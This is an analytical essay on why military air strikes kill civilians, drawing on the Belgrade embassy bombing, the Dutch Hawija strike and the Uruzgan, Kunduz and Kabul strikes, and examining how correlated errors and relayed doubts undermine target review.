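Human Rights Watch counted 47 air strikes in Afghanistan that killed civilians between January 2006 and July 2008, with 556 deaths in all. It identified only two as planned strikes, one in 2006 and one in 2007, and was unsure about the first. NATO and Central Command disputed the casualty figures, according to AIN's *Report scores civilian deaths shortcomings US NATO Afghan air ops* (2008), but the other 45 strikes would still far outnumber the planned ones even if a fair number were recorded wrongly.

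The comparison counts only strikes that killed civilians, which is a harder problem. Judging which kind was more dangerous also requires the total number of strikes of each kind. If just 4% of all strikes were planned, planned and unplanned strikes were about equally likely to kill civilians. If 85% were unplanned, as in the later campaign against the Islamic State, an unplanned strike was about four times as likely to kill civilians. That would still be a large difference, but it would be much smaller than the ratio of 45 to two and would rest on only two planned strikes that killed civilians.

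The two kinds of strike also happen in different circumstances. Ground troops often run into insurgents unexpectedly because they had poor intelligence, and some insurgents fired from occupied homes and stopped the families from leaving. A reviewer with an extra hour might have learned nothing more about who was inside. In planned strikes, commanders can also choose the hour and the weapon that put the fewest civilians at risk, as Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) explains. Some of the difference must therefore come from better planning, even if reviewers catch no more errors.

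Events in Afghanistan in 2007 suggest that hurried strikes can be made less deadly for civilians. That July, after protests from President Hamid Karzai, the United States and NATO announced that they would use smaller bombs and delay attacks that might harm civilians. Air strikes killed 272 civilians in the first seven months of the year and 49 in the last five, although the tonnage of bombs rose. Human Rights Watch thought the changes might have had some effect. But strikes killed 119 civilians in the first seven months of 2008, and the fighting had changed too, so the new rules may not explain the whole drop in 2007.

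The 2003 air war in Iraq is a useful second case because it included different kinds of hurried strikes. Many air strikes on Iraqi forces in the field were on targets that had only just appeared, but Human Rights Watch found no civilian deaths directly related to air strikes on those forces, apart from those involving cluster bombs. The hurried strikes that killed many civilians were aimed at Iraqi leaders, often in crowded neighborhoods and based on phone positions. None of these 50 strikes killed the intended person, and the four that the group studied most closely killed 42 civilians. Speed seems to have been most dangerous when staff had weak information and many people lived nearby.

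During the battle for Mosul, an American air commander told CENTCOM's news service that the military tries to limit harm to civilians at every stage, in both deliberate and dynamic strikes. The effort may well be real, but Smith, writing in an Air Force journal, accepts that the compressed timelines of dynamic targeting contributed to higher-than-expected civilian casualties early in the Afghan war. The records make it likely that haste leads to civilian deaths, but they don't show how many of those deaths a longer review would have prevented. Extra time doesn't always help, either, since the 2010 error in Uruzgan followed hours of watching.

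## Does the reviewer see anything the proposer did not?

Extra time helps a reviewer only if there is something new to find. A reviewer who rereads the proposer's file may notice a slip, such as a coordinate that doesn't match the map. But if the file repeats a false database entry and the reviewer checks it against the same database, the entry will appear correct no matter how long the reviewer takes.

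Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong proposals, and a strike goes ahead only if both approve it. If their misses are independent, so that an error missed by the first reviewer is no more likely to be missed by the second, 20% of 20%, or 4%, of wrong proposals get through. But suppose half of the wrong proposals rest on an outdated record that both reviewers trust and neither can correct. All of those get through, along with 4% of the other half, for a total of 52% of wrong proposals.

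In general, where *s* is the share of wrong proposals that rest on the shared record, *m* is the share of the other errors that each reviewer misses and *n* is the number of reviewers:

share of wrong proposals that get through = *s* + (1 − *s*)*m*ⁿ

| Reviewers | No shared errors | Half of the errors in a shared record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 4% | 52% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 50.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 50.02% |

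When everyone works from the same record, adding a third reviewer stops fewer than two more wrong proposals in every 100, and at least 50% get through however many reviewers there are. Giving one of the original two reviewers another source would help far more. If that reviewer could correct half of the stale records, 27% of wrong proposals would get through.

The jump from 4% to 52% overstates the effect of sharing a record, because the stale record also makes each reviewer worse. Each reviewer alone now misses 60% of wrong proposals. If each still missed 20%, and the stale record accounted for half of those misses, about 11% of wrong proposals would get past both. That is nearly three times the 4% a commander might expect from two reviewers who each catch 80%.

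### The embassy in Belgrade

On May 7, 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The fullest official explanations are *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), which a senior State Department official presented to the Chinese government in June, and *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), which CIA director Tenet gave to a House committee in July. Both men said the intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency involved in buying military equipment. That building was about 300 meters from the embassy.

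The CIA had the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but not its coordinates. Staff consulted maps from 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none marked the building. An intelligence officer in Washington estimated its position from places that were marked, including two hotels about a mile away. The officer drew lines from the hotels' known addresses across to Bulevar Umetnosti, assuming that parallel streets were numbered the same way. They weren't, and the estimated position was the embassy's. The US military teaches this technique for finding rough positions in the field, but it is far too imprecise for aiming bombs at a building.

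Nobody at the three CIA meetings on the target asked how the officer had found it. The file carried no warning about the location, so reviewers at US European Command and the Pentagon assumed the location was right. European Command compared the coordinates on the target sheet with the ones an analyst had entered in a database. This comparison could reveal a typing error but not a wrong building, and Tenet called it a "circular process."

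Staff also searched for anything off-limits near the coordinates. Every database that mentioned the embassy still had its pre-1996 address, about four miles away. The no-strike list had the same mistake because, as Pickering explained, it was not compiled independently of the target databases. Satellite images showed no flag or seal. Staff did spot an athletic facility nearby, and they chose midnight for the attack partly so that nobody would be in it, according to Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre, who testified alongside Tenet.

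Knowing either where the directorate was or what stood at the coordinates would have exposed the error. Both facts were available outside the targeting system. The embassy's address was in the phone book, American officials had visited the building, and some CIA employees knew where it was. Nobody consulted these sources because nobody had a reason to look for an embassy.

One intelligence officer did remember seeing, a few years earlier, that the directorate's headquarters was a block from the marked building. Targeting was not his job, and he heard of the proposal by chance. On May 4 he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target. That evening he found further evidence that he was right, but he left for a training course without managing to pass it on. When he returned on the afternoon of May 7, he found the building on that night's list. He couldn't reach the officer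 he had called and told another, but the bomber was already on its way. Staff in Europe said they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate.

The CIA later fired one employee and disciplined six others, according to The Independent's *CIA fires official over Chinese Embassy bombing*. Tenet praised an official who had raised concerns about the target. Julian Dixon, the senior Democrat on the House committee, pointed out that even if the officer, apparently the same man, had stopped the bombing, that would not have shown that the system worked, because he had come across the proposal by luck.

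Hamre told the committee that the system for locating targets had worked for 99.9% of those struck. NATO attacked more than 900 targets, so a single mistake gives roughly that figure. But the record would have been the same if analysts had put only one target in the wrong place and reviewers had never caught anything. Pickering said that so many correct locations had made everyone confident in the procedures, which was partly why nobody questioned the wrong one.

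CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing* reports that China rejected the American explanation as "unconvincing" and said the United States must have known where the embassy was. American officials acknowledged that many Americans knew, but said the people handling the target did not. Tenet's and Pickering's accounts agree closely, but this adds little support because both drew on the same government investigations. The committee's own staff also interviewed officers on both ends of the telephone calls and read the original targeting documents, and its leaders accepted that the bombing was a mistake. That makes the official account credible, although the committee still found disputes about what people had said in the calls.

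The databases were out of date because analysts had built them to catalog targets and gave embassies little attention, and because updating was often the first work to stop when staff were short. Such errors stay in a database after the people who made them have left. An outdated entry was also a cause of the strike on the Minab school in 2026.

### What the Dutch officers saw at Hawija

A 2015 Dutch airstrike in Iraq bears on whether an ally with its own veto is a better safeguard than another office in the same government. Just after midnight on June 3, two F-16s bombed warehouses in Hawija that the Islamic State was using to make car bombs. Explosives stored there blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding area. An American investigation summary, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), records 136 destroyed buildings. The Dutch defense minister puts the toll at 70 or more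 civilians in *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026), while the peace organization PAX counts at least 85 in *Committee Sorgdrager*.

Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), an independent commission's report on what the Dutch had known, describes the "red card holders," officers at the coalition's air operations center in Qatar who could refuse a strike on their country's behalf. The Netherlands had two, both pilots, who had arrived that May. They had no intelligence specialist with them to judge the material, and their legal adviser was in Jordan because the Americans restricted access to the center's intelligence mainly to the "Five Eyes," an alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

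American analysts had located the site in December 2014 and watched it until May. The slides at a coalition meeting on May 29 labeled it a car-bomb factory and listed about six detections of homemade explosives, each from a few minutes of observation, but gave no quantities. Under collateral damage, the slides mentioned only the warehouses to the east and west.

The American file contained a warning that the Dutch apparently never saw. When the CIA endorsed the target, relying on four human sources, it noted a risk of collateral damage from the "adjacent residential neighbourhood." One red card holder told the commission that he could not remember anyone mentioning the CIA in any discussion of a target. He recalled an industrial area with no housing within a few hundred meters. But three residential districts formed a half circle around the site, and people lived in the industrial zone itself,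 including families displaced by the war. One of the pilots said he had not known exactly where the housing was. Both men were recalling events from more than six years earlier, but the commission also found that the pilots' target package left out the residential areas.

The damage estimate had a more serious gap, as it seems to have left out what would happen if the explosives in the warehouses went off. The calculation the commission describes used the blast and fragments of the bombs to be dropped. American planners had first proposed five 500-pound bombs, which apparently broke the coalition's rule that the expected number of civilian deaths had to be zero. They switched to one 500-pound bomb and five 250-pound bombs, which lowered the estimate to one death by day, the site's guard, and none at night. The 500-pound bomb turned out to be a dud, so the stored explosives must have caused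 most of the destruction.

A member of the lower house of the Dutch parliament later recalled reading that secondary explosions were practically impossible to estimate. If so, a forecast of zero deaths was misleading, because it covered only part of what the strike might do. Officers did have some reason for confidence. People who spoke to the commission said that earlier strikes of this kind had set off small secondary explosions and caused no extra damage.

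The red card holders objected when they saw that the "night attack" was planned for 9 p.m., because people would be outdoors in the cool of the evening. One also recalled worshippers walking home from a mosque through the industrial area. The American planner resisted, since a later attack meant rearranging a tanker aircraft, but then agreed to 11:58 p.m. As in Belgrade, reviewers chose midnight to protect the people they knew about, but this time the families nearby were likely to be at home at that hour.

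These officers had two days, the authority to refuse and a willingness to use it, but they lacked information and someone trained to judge it. They might not have refused even if they had read the CIA's comment, since the Americans had read it and went ahead. But other Dutch decisions suggest that information could change the outcome. That same month, the Dutch turned down a mission after extra video showed civilians near the target. One red card holder recalled that the Netherlands had declined to bomb a chlorine gas facility after the estimate showed that civilians might die.

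The government accepted all of the commission's recommendations in March 2025, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). It admitted it had sent too few staff, but expected to keep relying on other countries for intelligence. Investigators then learned of video that a Dutch F-16 had filmed the morning after the strike. The ministry had wrongly told them the video was overwritten. The commission sharpened several findings but kept its main conclusion, that the Netherlands had lacked intelligence and knowingly taken risks. In January 2026 the defense minister apologized in person in Hawija, although the cabinet still considers the strike lawful.

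A second Dutch strike suggests that Hawija was not just a freak explosion. On March 22, 2016, Dutch F-16s hit a building on the university campus in Mosul that the coalition had identified as an Islamic State headquarters. It was most likely a residence, and the strike probably killed seven civilians. Defensiestaf's *Onderzoeksrapport ‘Mosul’* (2026), an inquiry by the Dutch defense staff, found that everyone had followed the procedures and that nothing in the available information gave cause for doubt. The Netherlands had by then moved its legal adviser to Qatar, but a lawyer who gets the same summary as the pilot has no better way of knowing who lives in a building. The first Dutch intelligence specialist did not arrive until the middle of that year.

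### What would count as independent information?

Fresh imagery is the most obvious source of new information, and it works best when the error concerns people or vehicles. In October 2014 a Dutch pilot saw two unidentified vehicles enter the picture after he had released a laser-guided bomb, and he steered it onto empty ground. The pilots at Hawija could not have done this with their small, satellite-guided bombs. They released them 8 to 16 kilometers from the target, and a drone arrived only after the explosion. A satellite photograph from May 19, which the commission reproduces, would probably have shown the Dutch the housing near the site, but not how much explosive was inside the site. Imagery did not help in Belgrade, because the embassy looked like an office building from above.

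Reviewers can also look for a second source, but they need to know where each source got its facts. Two databases that copied the embassy's old address from the same place are one source, as are two informants who heard the same rumor. A separate source can still be wrong. Some Yugoslav government maps printed after 1996 did not show the embassy's new location, so a reviewer who consulted one of them might have felt reassured.

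Local knowledge would very likely have prevented the Belgrade bombing. A CIA operative made this argument in a lawsuit, saying his boss should have checked with people who knew the city firsthand, according to the Associated Press' *CIA officer says embassy bombing avoidable*. He was contesting his own share of the blame, but Tenet and Pickering conceded much the same point. Such knowledge is harder to get from a town under enemy control, and people who have it may still approve a strike. Iraq's former defense minister told the Dutch commission that he had endorsed the Hawija strike when he was the local sector commander, because he thought the factory had to be destroyed even if people died.

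Access to the underlying intelligence lets a reviewer see what a summary has dropped, such as the CIA's remark about the neighborhood. The same issue arises over how much raw intelligence reviewers could see in Gaza. But access helps little unless someone can judge the material. Denmark sent a red card holder, a lawyer and an intelligence officer to Qatar from the start. A Danish military academic told the commission that when the Danes refused missions, it was usually because the intelligence officer thought the evidence was too weak. This is one person's account, with no figures, but it is encouraging because Denmark was outside the Five Eyes too. Its officer presumably saw restricted files like everyone else's and could still recognize weak evidence.

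### What would partial independence cost?

Allies and lawyers can't rebuild every file. Dutch F-16s used weapons more than 2,100 times in their two tours against the Islamic State, and the only red card holder worked about 16 hours a day, without days off, until a second arrived. The United States also has legitimate reasons to protect its sources. Measuring streets in Belgrade would take a lawyer's time away from legal review, and the analyst is probably better at it. Tenet even said that nobody could keep databases current for every city in the world.

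This is a good argument against checking every target from scratch, but not against checking some of them. Suppose an analyst needs two days to establish independently what a building is. Checking all 900 targets in the 78-day Kosovo campaign would have occupied about 23 analysts every day of the war. Checking one in ten would have needed two or three.

The benefit depends on which tenth of the files the analysts choose. In the example where 52 of every 100 wrong proposals get past two reviewers, 50 of the 52 rest on the stale record. If the analysts picked files at random and made no mistakes, they would catch about five of those 50, and 47 wrong proposals would still get through. If they chose well enough to include half of the stale files, about 27 would get through. The check would delay the chosen targets by about two days.

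Hamre sensibly proposed that when a target's location is inherently uncertain, the file should state how the analyst found it and how confident the analyst was. He told the committee that an office building in a city is such a target, whereas few things look like an oil refinery, so analysts don't need extra proof of where one is. He said reviewers would not have approved the Belgrade strike on the strength of that file if they had known the method used. He said this in hindsight, but the method was crude enough that he is probably right.

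The Dutch cases suggest other kinds of files that deserve a closer look. Defensiestaf recommends considering how much time has passed since the last intelligence update, which would identify buildings that families could have moved into since then. The Hawija file would also have deserved a closer look, because nobody had stated how much explosive was in a warehouse near homes. Even if the Americans had no figure, a red card holder who asked for one would have learned that the estimate of zero deaths was incomplete.

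For a small country, the cheapest improvement may be to add a couple of well-chosen posts. Denmark managed with a lawyer and an intelligence officer beside its red card holder, and Just Security recommends a similar minimum for every state. These people could not redo the Americans' work, but they could ask how a fact was established and when it was last checked. Answering takes a minute or two if the information is in the file. In the Belgrade case it wasn't, so a reviewer would have had to telephone the officer who drew the lines.

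## Why do strikes go ahead when someone has doubts?

A reviewer who notices a problem still has to communicate that doubt to the person who decides. Before the Belgrade bombing, an intelligence officer telephoned a warning, but staff in Europe understood it as milder than he intended. The fullest public record of doubts failing to get through concerns an American helicopter attack on three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on February 21, 2010, which killed up to 23 civilians and injured 12 more.

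General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, had Major General Timothy McHale investigate the strike. McHale's team held 57 interviews and compiled a file of more than 2,000 pages, which the Pentagon released in May 2011 after the American Civil Liberties Union went to court. The Los Angeles Times had already published the drone crew's radio and cockpit conversations in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011).

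Derek Gregory, a geographer, reconstructed the night from the whole file in a series of essays that begins with Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)*. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) focuses on how the people involved talked through the rules. The file contains no interview with the drone's camera operator, no video apart from two still frames, and only those typed messages that witnesses read out or mentioned.

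### Who could see the vehicles

At about 3 a.m., a 12-man Special Forces team and some 50 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod to look for a bomb factory. They had to wait for daylight to search, and in the meantime they intercepted radio messages urging Taliban fighters to gather and attack. The team's captain, as ground commander, could order a strike. An Air Force sergeant, the air controller, spoke to the aircrews for him.

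Neither the ground commander nor the air controller could see the vehicles. They had left behind the receiver for the drone's video, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)*, so they relied on what the drone's crew told them by radio from Nevada. The crew were a pilot, a camera operator and an intelligence coordinator. Image analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat room. The crew could read the chat, but the air controller couldn't, and the analysts had no way to call him. Any doubt the analysts had would reach the ground commander only if the crew passed it on.

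A gunship reported the vehicles at 4:54 a.m. The air controller answered that they were "bad" and that he would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage." Holder points out that nothing tied the vehicles to the intercepted messages except being in the same area. The passengers were mostly Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, who were traveling together for safety. Some were students or shopkeepers, and others had medical appointments.

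The ground commander had doubts too, and at first he acted on them. At 5:14 the gunship's commander announced that he was ready to fire. A few minutes later the air controller conceded that the situation didn't fit the rules of engagement, because the vehicles were far away and nobody had identified weapons. The gunship ran low on fuel and left without firing. Because the ground commander had authority, his doubts held off an attack for more than three hours.

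### How two children became one adolescent

At 5:36 the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. This annoyed the drone crew. The camera operator swore and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot asked why the analyst hadn't said "possible child," and why analysts were so quick to report children but not rifles. He then told the air controller that the analysts had seen a possible rifle and two "possible children."

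When a sergeant later read the analysts' messages aloud to McHale's team, none contained the word "possible," according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. But the sergeant may not have read them word for word, and maintained that everything had been only "possible" before the strike. The pilot told the investigators that he used the word whenever an analyst reported something the crew weren't sure of. That habit is reasonable if the listener knows who is unsure, but the air controller could not have known that the analysts had been definite and the crew were unsure.

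The analysts had some reason to be careful about what they reported. The most senior of them that night worked for a contractor, and she told McHale that she had to be completely comfortable with any assessment she made because the Air Force could complain to her employer. A definite statement from her probably deserved more weight than the crew gave it.

At 5:40 the analysts wrote that a man had helped a child into the back of a vehicle. The crew thought they saw a scuffle as people climbed in. A minute later the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without consulting the analysts. We cannot be sure that both descriptions refer to the same moment.

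The subject came up again two hours later, when the pilot reported 21 "military-age males," no women and two possible children. The air controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed they were about 12 and suggested "adolescents." The pilot passed on "early teens," while the analysts agreed to "adolescents" and then reduced the number to one. The air controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous. Holder notes that only the descriptions changed during these two minutes, not the situation on the ground.

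The Americans at Khod had some basis for thinking that fighters could be young. The ground commander told McHale that some of the Afghans working with his own team were as young as 12, and the air controller said that to him a military-age male could be 13. But nobody had seen these children with weapons. The controller's remark was true of an armed 12-year-old, but it was not evidence that this child was armed.

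### What positive identification came to mean

Positive identification (PID) is meant to establish that a target is lawful, but during the night it came to mean spotting a gun. The crew would report that they could not "PID weapons," and several people treated seeing enough rifles as proof that the target was lawful. McHale objected that identifying weapons is "neither required nor sufficient." Rifles were common among Afghan men, including those with good reason to fear the Taliban.

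The crew and analysts watched for more than three and a half hours and counted three weapons as identified. The pilot first told investigators of some 200 sightings of long, cylindrical objects, then said that about 30 weapons had been seen in all, and then that the analysts had definitely identified one or perhaps two. Searchers found no weapons in the wreckage.

The crew also explained not seeing weapons by saying that the men had wrapped them in their clothes. This made the search useless as a test, because either a visible rifle or the lack of one could be taken as proof that a man was a fighter. If people reason this way, nothing they see on camera can count in a man's favor, and they become more certain the longer they watch.

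Holder argues that the rules encouraged this. They set conditions the team had to meet before it could fire, and people worked to meet them by finding weapons, establishing that the passengers were men, and describing the driving as "tactical." A report of children then seemed like an obstacle to the strike rather than a reason to ask who was in the vehicles. Holder does not accuse anyone of knowingly misdescribing civilians, and accepts that one case can't establish how common the pattern is. The argument fits the drone crew's conversations well but the ground commander's conduct less well, since for hours he treated the unmet conditions as a reason not to fire.

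### "Too far away" to be flanking

Shortly before 7 a.m., two fighter jets that the ground commander had not wanted flew overhead. The vehicles had been heading south toward Khod, but now they turned west. At 7:08 the air controller said the vehicles were either trying to come around the side of his force or going west to avoid it.

The senior analyst, who had a map open, thought the vehicles were leaving, and at 7:10 she typed that they seemed to be "evading the area." The coordinator in Nevada replied that they might be flanking and that it was too soon to tell. She wrote back more firmly that they were "too far away from blue [friendly] forces to be flanking." The coordinator answered that the jets had spooked them. The crew never gave her view to the air controller. She didn't know that, and she and her colleagues were astonished when the first vehicle exploded.

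The pilot defended flanking as the "most conservative" reading, because it protected the soldiers on the ground. One of McHale's officers, a former brigade commander, took "conservative" to mean not firing. Both meanings are sensible, and the pilot could have satisfied both by telling the air controller the two readings and who held each.

A rough calculation suggests how much these changes could matter. Suppose the ground commander begins 90% sure that the vehicles are hostile, which is odds of 9 to 1. Each new report should change the odds like this:

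new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if hostile ÷ chance of the report if civilian)

Suppose the odds that a convoy is hostile start at 9 to 1, and that analysts would report children in 60% of civilian convoys and 10% of hostile ones. A report of children then divides the odds by six, to 1.5 to 1. If 60% of civilian convoys and 20% of hostile ones would turn away from the village, seeing the convoy turn away divides the odds by three, to 0.5 to 1. But suppose analysts instead report an "adolescent," which they might do for 60% of civilian convoys and 40% of hostile ones. The odds then fall only to 6 to 1, and they stay there if the turn could equally be a flanking move or a departure.

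| | Sure they are hostile, given the analysts' reports | Sure they are hostile, given the relayed versions |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 90% |
| After the report about children | 60% | 86% |
| After the turn west | 33% | 86% |

These percentages are invented. The ground commander also had other evidence that pointed toward an attack. He had more intercepted messages, and his men reported women and children leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign that fighting was about to begin. Although neither relayed version was an outright lie, together they left out most of what he should have learned from the analysts' reports.

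### Two plans for the same vehicles

Staff at the ground commander's headquarters in Kandahar could watch the drone's video on a large screen and read the analysts' messages, so they might have passed the analysts' doubts directly to him. But the captain on duty overnight had been in the post for three weeks, the senior officers were asleep, and the log has no entries for two hours after 5:36.

The day captain, who took over at 7:35, noticed that the vehicles were moving away from Khod and consulted a legal adviser, who thought there were not enough grounds for an air strike. By about 8:30 the headquarters had decided to send helicopters to stop the vehicles and search them. The ground commander did not know this and had decided to attack. He told McHale that he had reported his decision between 8:20 and 8:30, but investigators could not confirm this because they had no transcripts of his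 reports between 6:50 and the strike. The day captain insisted that headquarters would have stopped the attack if it had known.

The helicopters fired at 8:46. Investigators measured the vehicles at about 5.5 kilometers from Khod when the gunship's crew first saw them and about 15 kilometers away when the missiles hit. The ground commander thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, an officer at Kandahar thought 35 to 45 minutes, and one of the helicopter pilots thought about three hours. A colonel at a more senior headquarters, who wanted a strike, believed the vehicles were still getting closer. He had not looked at a map, and when an investigator pointed out the symbol on the video that showed the vehicles' direction, he said he had missed it.

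The caution in the request for helicopters was also lost as people relayed it. The ground commander had asked for them as a precaution, using "AirTIC," an informal Special Forces label for situations where they expected trouble. Further along the chain this became "TIC," for troops in contact, which means that soldiers are already exchanging fire. On the way to Khod, the helicopters' commander spoke of trucks with "heavy weapons," though the drone crew had identified none.

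### What McHale found, and what others dispute

McHale named four causes: ineffective command posts, the drone crew's actions, the ground commander's decision and poorly defined terms. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan said in its public summary, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything but an attacking force. McHale wrote that the ground commander had shown patience but that "the time bought by that patience was wasted," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. He found that the strike complied with the rules of engagement but went against the intent of McChrystal's orders on protecting civilians. McChrystal reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

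One of McHale's investigators marked 19 passages in the transcript in which the crew seemed inclined to confirm a good target and 13 in which they had altered the analysts' assessments to fit that inclination. The crew's squadron commander replied that they had grumbled only inside the cockpit and that this had not affected what the pilot said over the radio. He added that the air controller had been leaning toward a strike before the crew arrived.

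He was right about the air controller, who had called the vehicles "bad" a quarter of an hour before the drone's camera found them, but wrong about the radio. The mentions of "possible" children and human shields, and the missing message about flanking, all affected what the ground commander heard. Gregory concludes that both sides had a point, and he spreads the responsibility more widely than McHale does. The crew adopted an interpretation that others had already formed, and then strengthened it.

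The Air Force held a second inquiry, under Brigadier General Robert Otto, who thought McHale had overstated the crew's part. Otto held that the pilot had acted responsibly by reporting only positions and directions and letting the ground commander decide whether the vehicles were flanking or leaving. Gregory objects that the commander made that judgment without knowing that an analyst disagreed. I think this is the decisive point against Otto, because leaving out an opinion favors the opposite one when the listener has already heard it.

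Popular accounts of the strike focus heavily on the crew's coarse and eager conversation. Holder warns in *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* that this focus can hide failures elsewhere in the organization. The crew seem to have been surprised when the attack came, which suggests they had little part in the final decision. A more polite crew could have softened the same reports, and the headquarters would have been no better able to notice.

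### Kunduz and Kabul

The gunship crew that attacked the Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz in 2015 had questions about the target before they fired. General John Campbell, then the US commander in Afghanistan, told reporters that November that the crew had moved farther away because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. From that distance, their coordinates led to an empty field, so they chose a large building nearby, which was the hospital. When the aircraft came closer, its instruments pointed to the correct building.

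The crew now had two candidate buildings. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, after exchanges with the ground commander and his air controller, they turned their weapons back to the first building, which roughly matched the description of the target. But Campbell said the ground commander couldn't see either building. He could describe the place he wanted to hit, but he couldn't tell that the crew were looking at a different one.

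Headquarters had the no-strike list but missed its chance to settle the question when the crew sent the hospital's coordinates. Hospital staff began calling American officials at about 2:19 a.m., 11 minutes after the firing started. The gunship kept firing until about 2:38, so nearly two-thirds of the attack took place after the first call. U.S. Central Command says it was unclear at first who was attacking the hospital. That helps explain the delay, because the crew and the ground commander both believed the gunship was firing at another building, so news of a hospital under fire would not have seemed to concern them. The investigation counted at least 30 dead, and the charity later raised the figure to 42.

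On August 29, 2021, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport. The people directing the drone had followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing another bombing. Ahmadi worked for an American aid group, and the containers he had loaded into the car held water.

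Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and blamed mistakes in carrying it out, combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The team had intelligence about a white Toyota of that kind, and once they had settled on this one, they read ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. Said also found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before launch, but stressed that a viewer would have to be looking for one to notice. He judged the team's conclusion wrong but not unreasonable given the information they had, and found no violation of the law of war.

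### Where a doubt loses its force

Doubts could plausibly get lost in four steps. Someone phrases the doubt as a question, someone else passes on a summary, the person who hears the summary already wants to act, and nobody writes the doubt down. The three cases support some of these steps much better than others.

| | Uruzgan | Kunduz | Kabul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrased as a question | Partly: the crew added "possible" to flat statements | Yes: the crew asked about the building | No evidence |
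| Passed on in summary | Yes | Probably | Little evidence |
| Heard by someone who wanted to act | Yes | Partly | Yes, in how the team read what they saw |
| Recorded nowhere | No: it was in a chat room the ground commander couldn't read | No: the hospital was on a list the crew couldn't reach | No evidence |

Analysts put their doubts about the Uruzgan strike in writing, and the Kunduz hospital was on the military's own no-strike list. In both cases, the person about to fire didn't have access to that information. Better logs would help investigators afterward but wouldn't necessarily save anyone, so the last step before a strike needs to change to get the information to the person firing.

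Stating a doubt plainly is not enough to stop a strike. The analyst's message about flanking was very blunt, but it got no further than her careful reports of children. Asking a question also has a weakness, as the Kunduz crew found, because whoever answers makes the judgment and may know less than the person asking.

Summaries do damage partly because there are so many of them. In the Uruzgan case, a doubt from an analyst in Florida had to pass through a coordinator, the pilot and the air controller to reach the ground commander. If each of these four handoffs preserved a warning 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about 41% of warnings would reach the commander intact. The real rates are unknown, and the losses were probably not independent, because everyone along the line expected the same attack.

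The Kabul strike doesn't fit the four steps well because Said's public account describes hardly any doubt. The team appear to have missed the child altogether. Confirmation bias can keep people from forming a doubt at all, as well as stop a warning from reaching the decision-maker, as in Uruzgan.

### Do the warnings only look clear now?

Anyone reading these files already knows the outcome. One of McHale's own officers said he was watching "this movie from the end back." The few messages about children stand out now, but at the time they arrived among hours of radio traffic, talk of engine trouble and news of an expected attack.

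Some of the mistakes in Uruzgan are excusable. The video was poor, and for most of the night the camera was on the lead pickup, whose passengers were all men. A military spokesman said at the time that the crew could see only a few people in the back of the truck while the others sat in closed cars, according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*. The analysts made mistakes too. They agreed with some of the weapons sightings, accepted the label "adolescents," and found the passengers' dawn prayer suspicious because their training had taught them to. They also do not seem to have written that these people might be civilians.

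The file doesn't show how often analysts reported children, or vehicles leaving, on nights when the target really was hostile. If such reports were usually wrong, the crew had some reason to discount them. McHale had only one night to judge by, because the rules for this kind of inquiry prevented him from examining comparable incidents.

The objection about hindsight does not apply to the crew's failure to pass on the analyst's messages. She sent her messages about flanking more than an hour and a half before anyone knew the outcome, and repeating them to the air controller would have taken a few seconds. The crew could have reported that she disagreed without knowing whether she was right. Officers at Kandahar, who were watching the same video, also saw before the strike that the vehicles were moving away.

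It is much less certain that her message would have saved the passengers. The air controller had already considered that the vehicles might be avoiding him, and the ground commander was receiving reports that seemed to confirm an attack. He might have fired anyway. But he could be persuaded, since earlier that night he had refused to fire because of distance and missing weapons.

The hindsight objection is weak for Kunduz, because the hospital's coordinates were on the no-strike list before the gunship took off. It is strongest for Kabul, where investigators already knew that children had died and could search the recorded video for a child. The team watching live was looking for a bomber and had about two minutes, with no warning that a child was there.

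## What happens when a reviewer says no?

The analysts and aircrews who had doubts in Uruzgan and Kunduz raised questions, but none formally objected to the strikes. The legal adviser is often best placed to object, and can have great influence despite having no veto. One lawyer told Jones that his advice had an "almost divine power" to make commanders hesitate or go against their intuition. Jones's Lieber Institute article describes a senior Air Force lawyer who felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer" because commanders also came to him for moral absolution.

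Liddick describes a lawyer's influence in nearly the same words as the first of these men, so the two may be the same person. An officer Liddick admired had warned him to give only legal advice. The commander would feel free to ignore a worry from other colleagues, but the same worry from a lawyer might stop him from acting.

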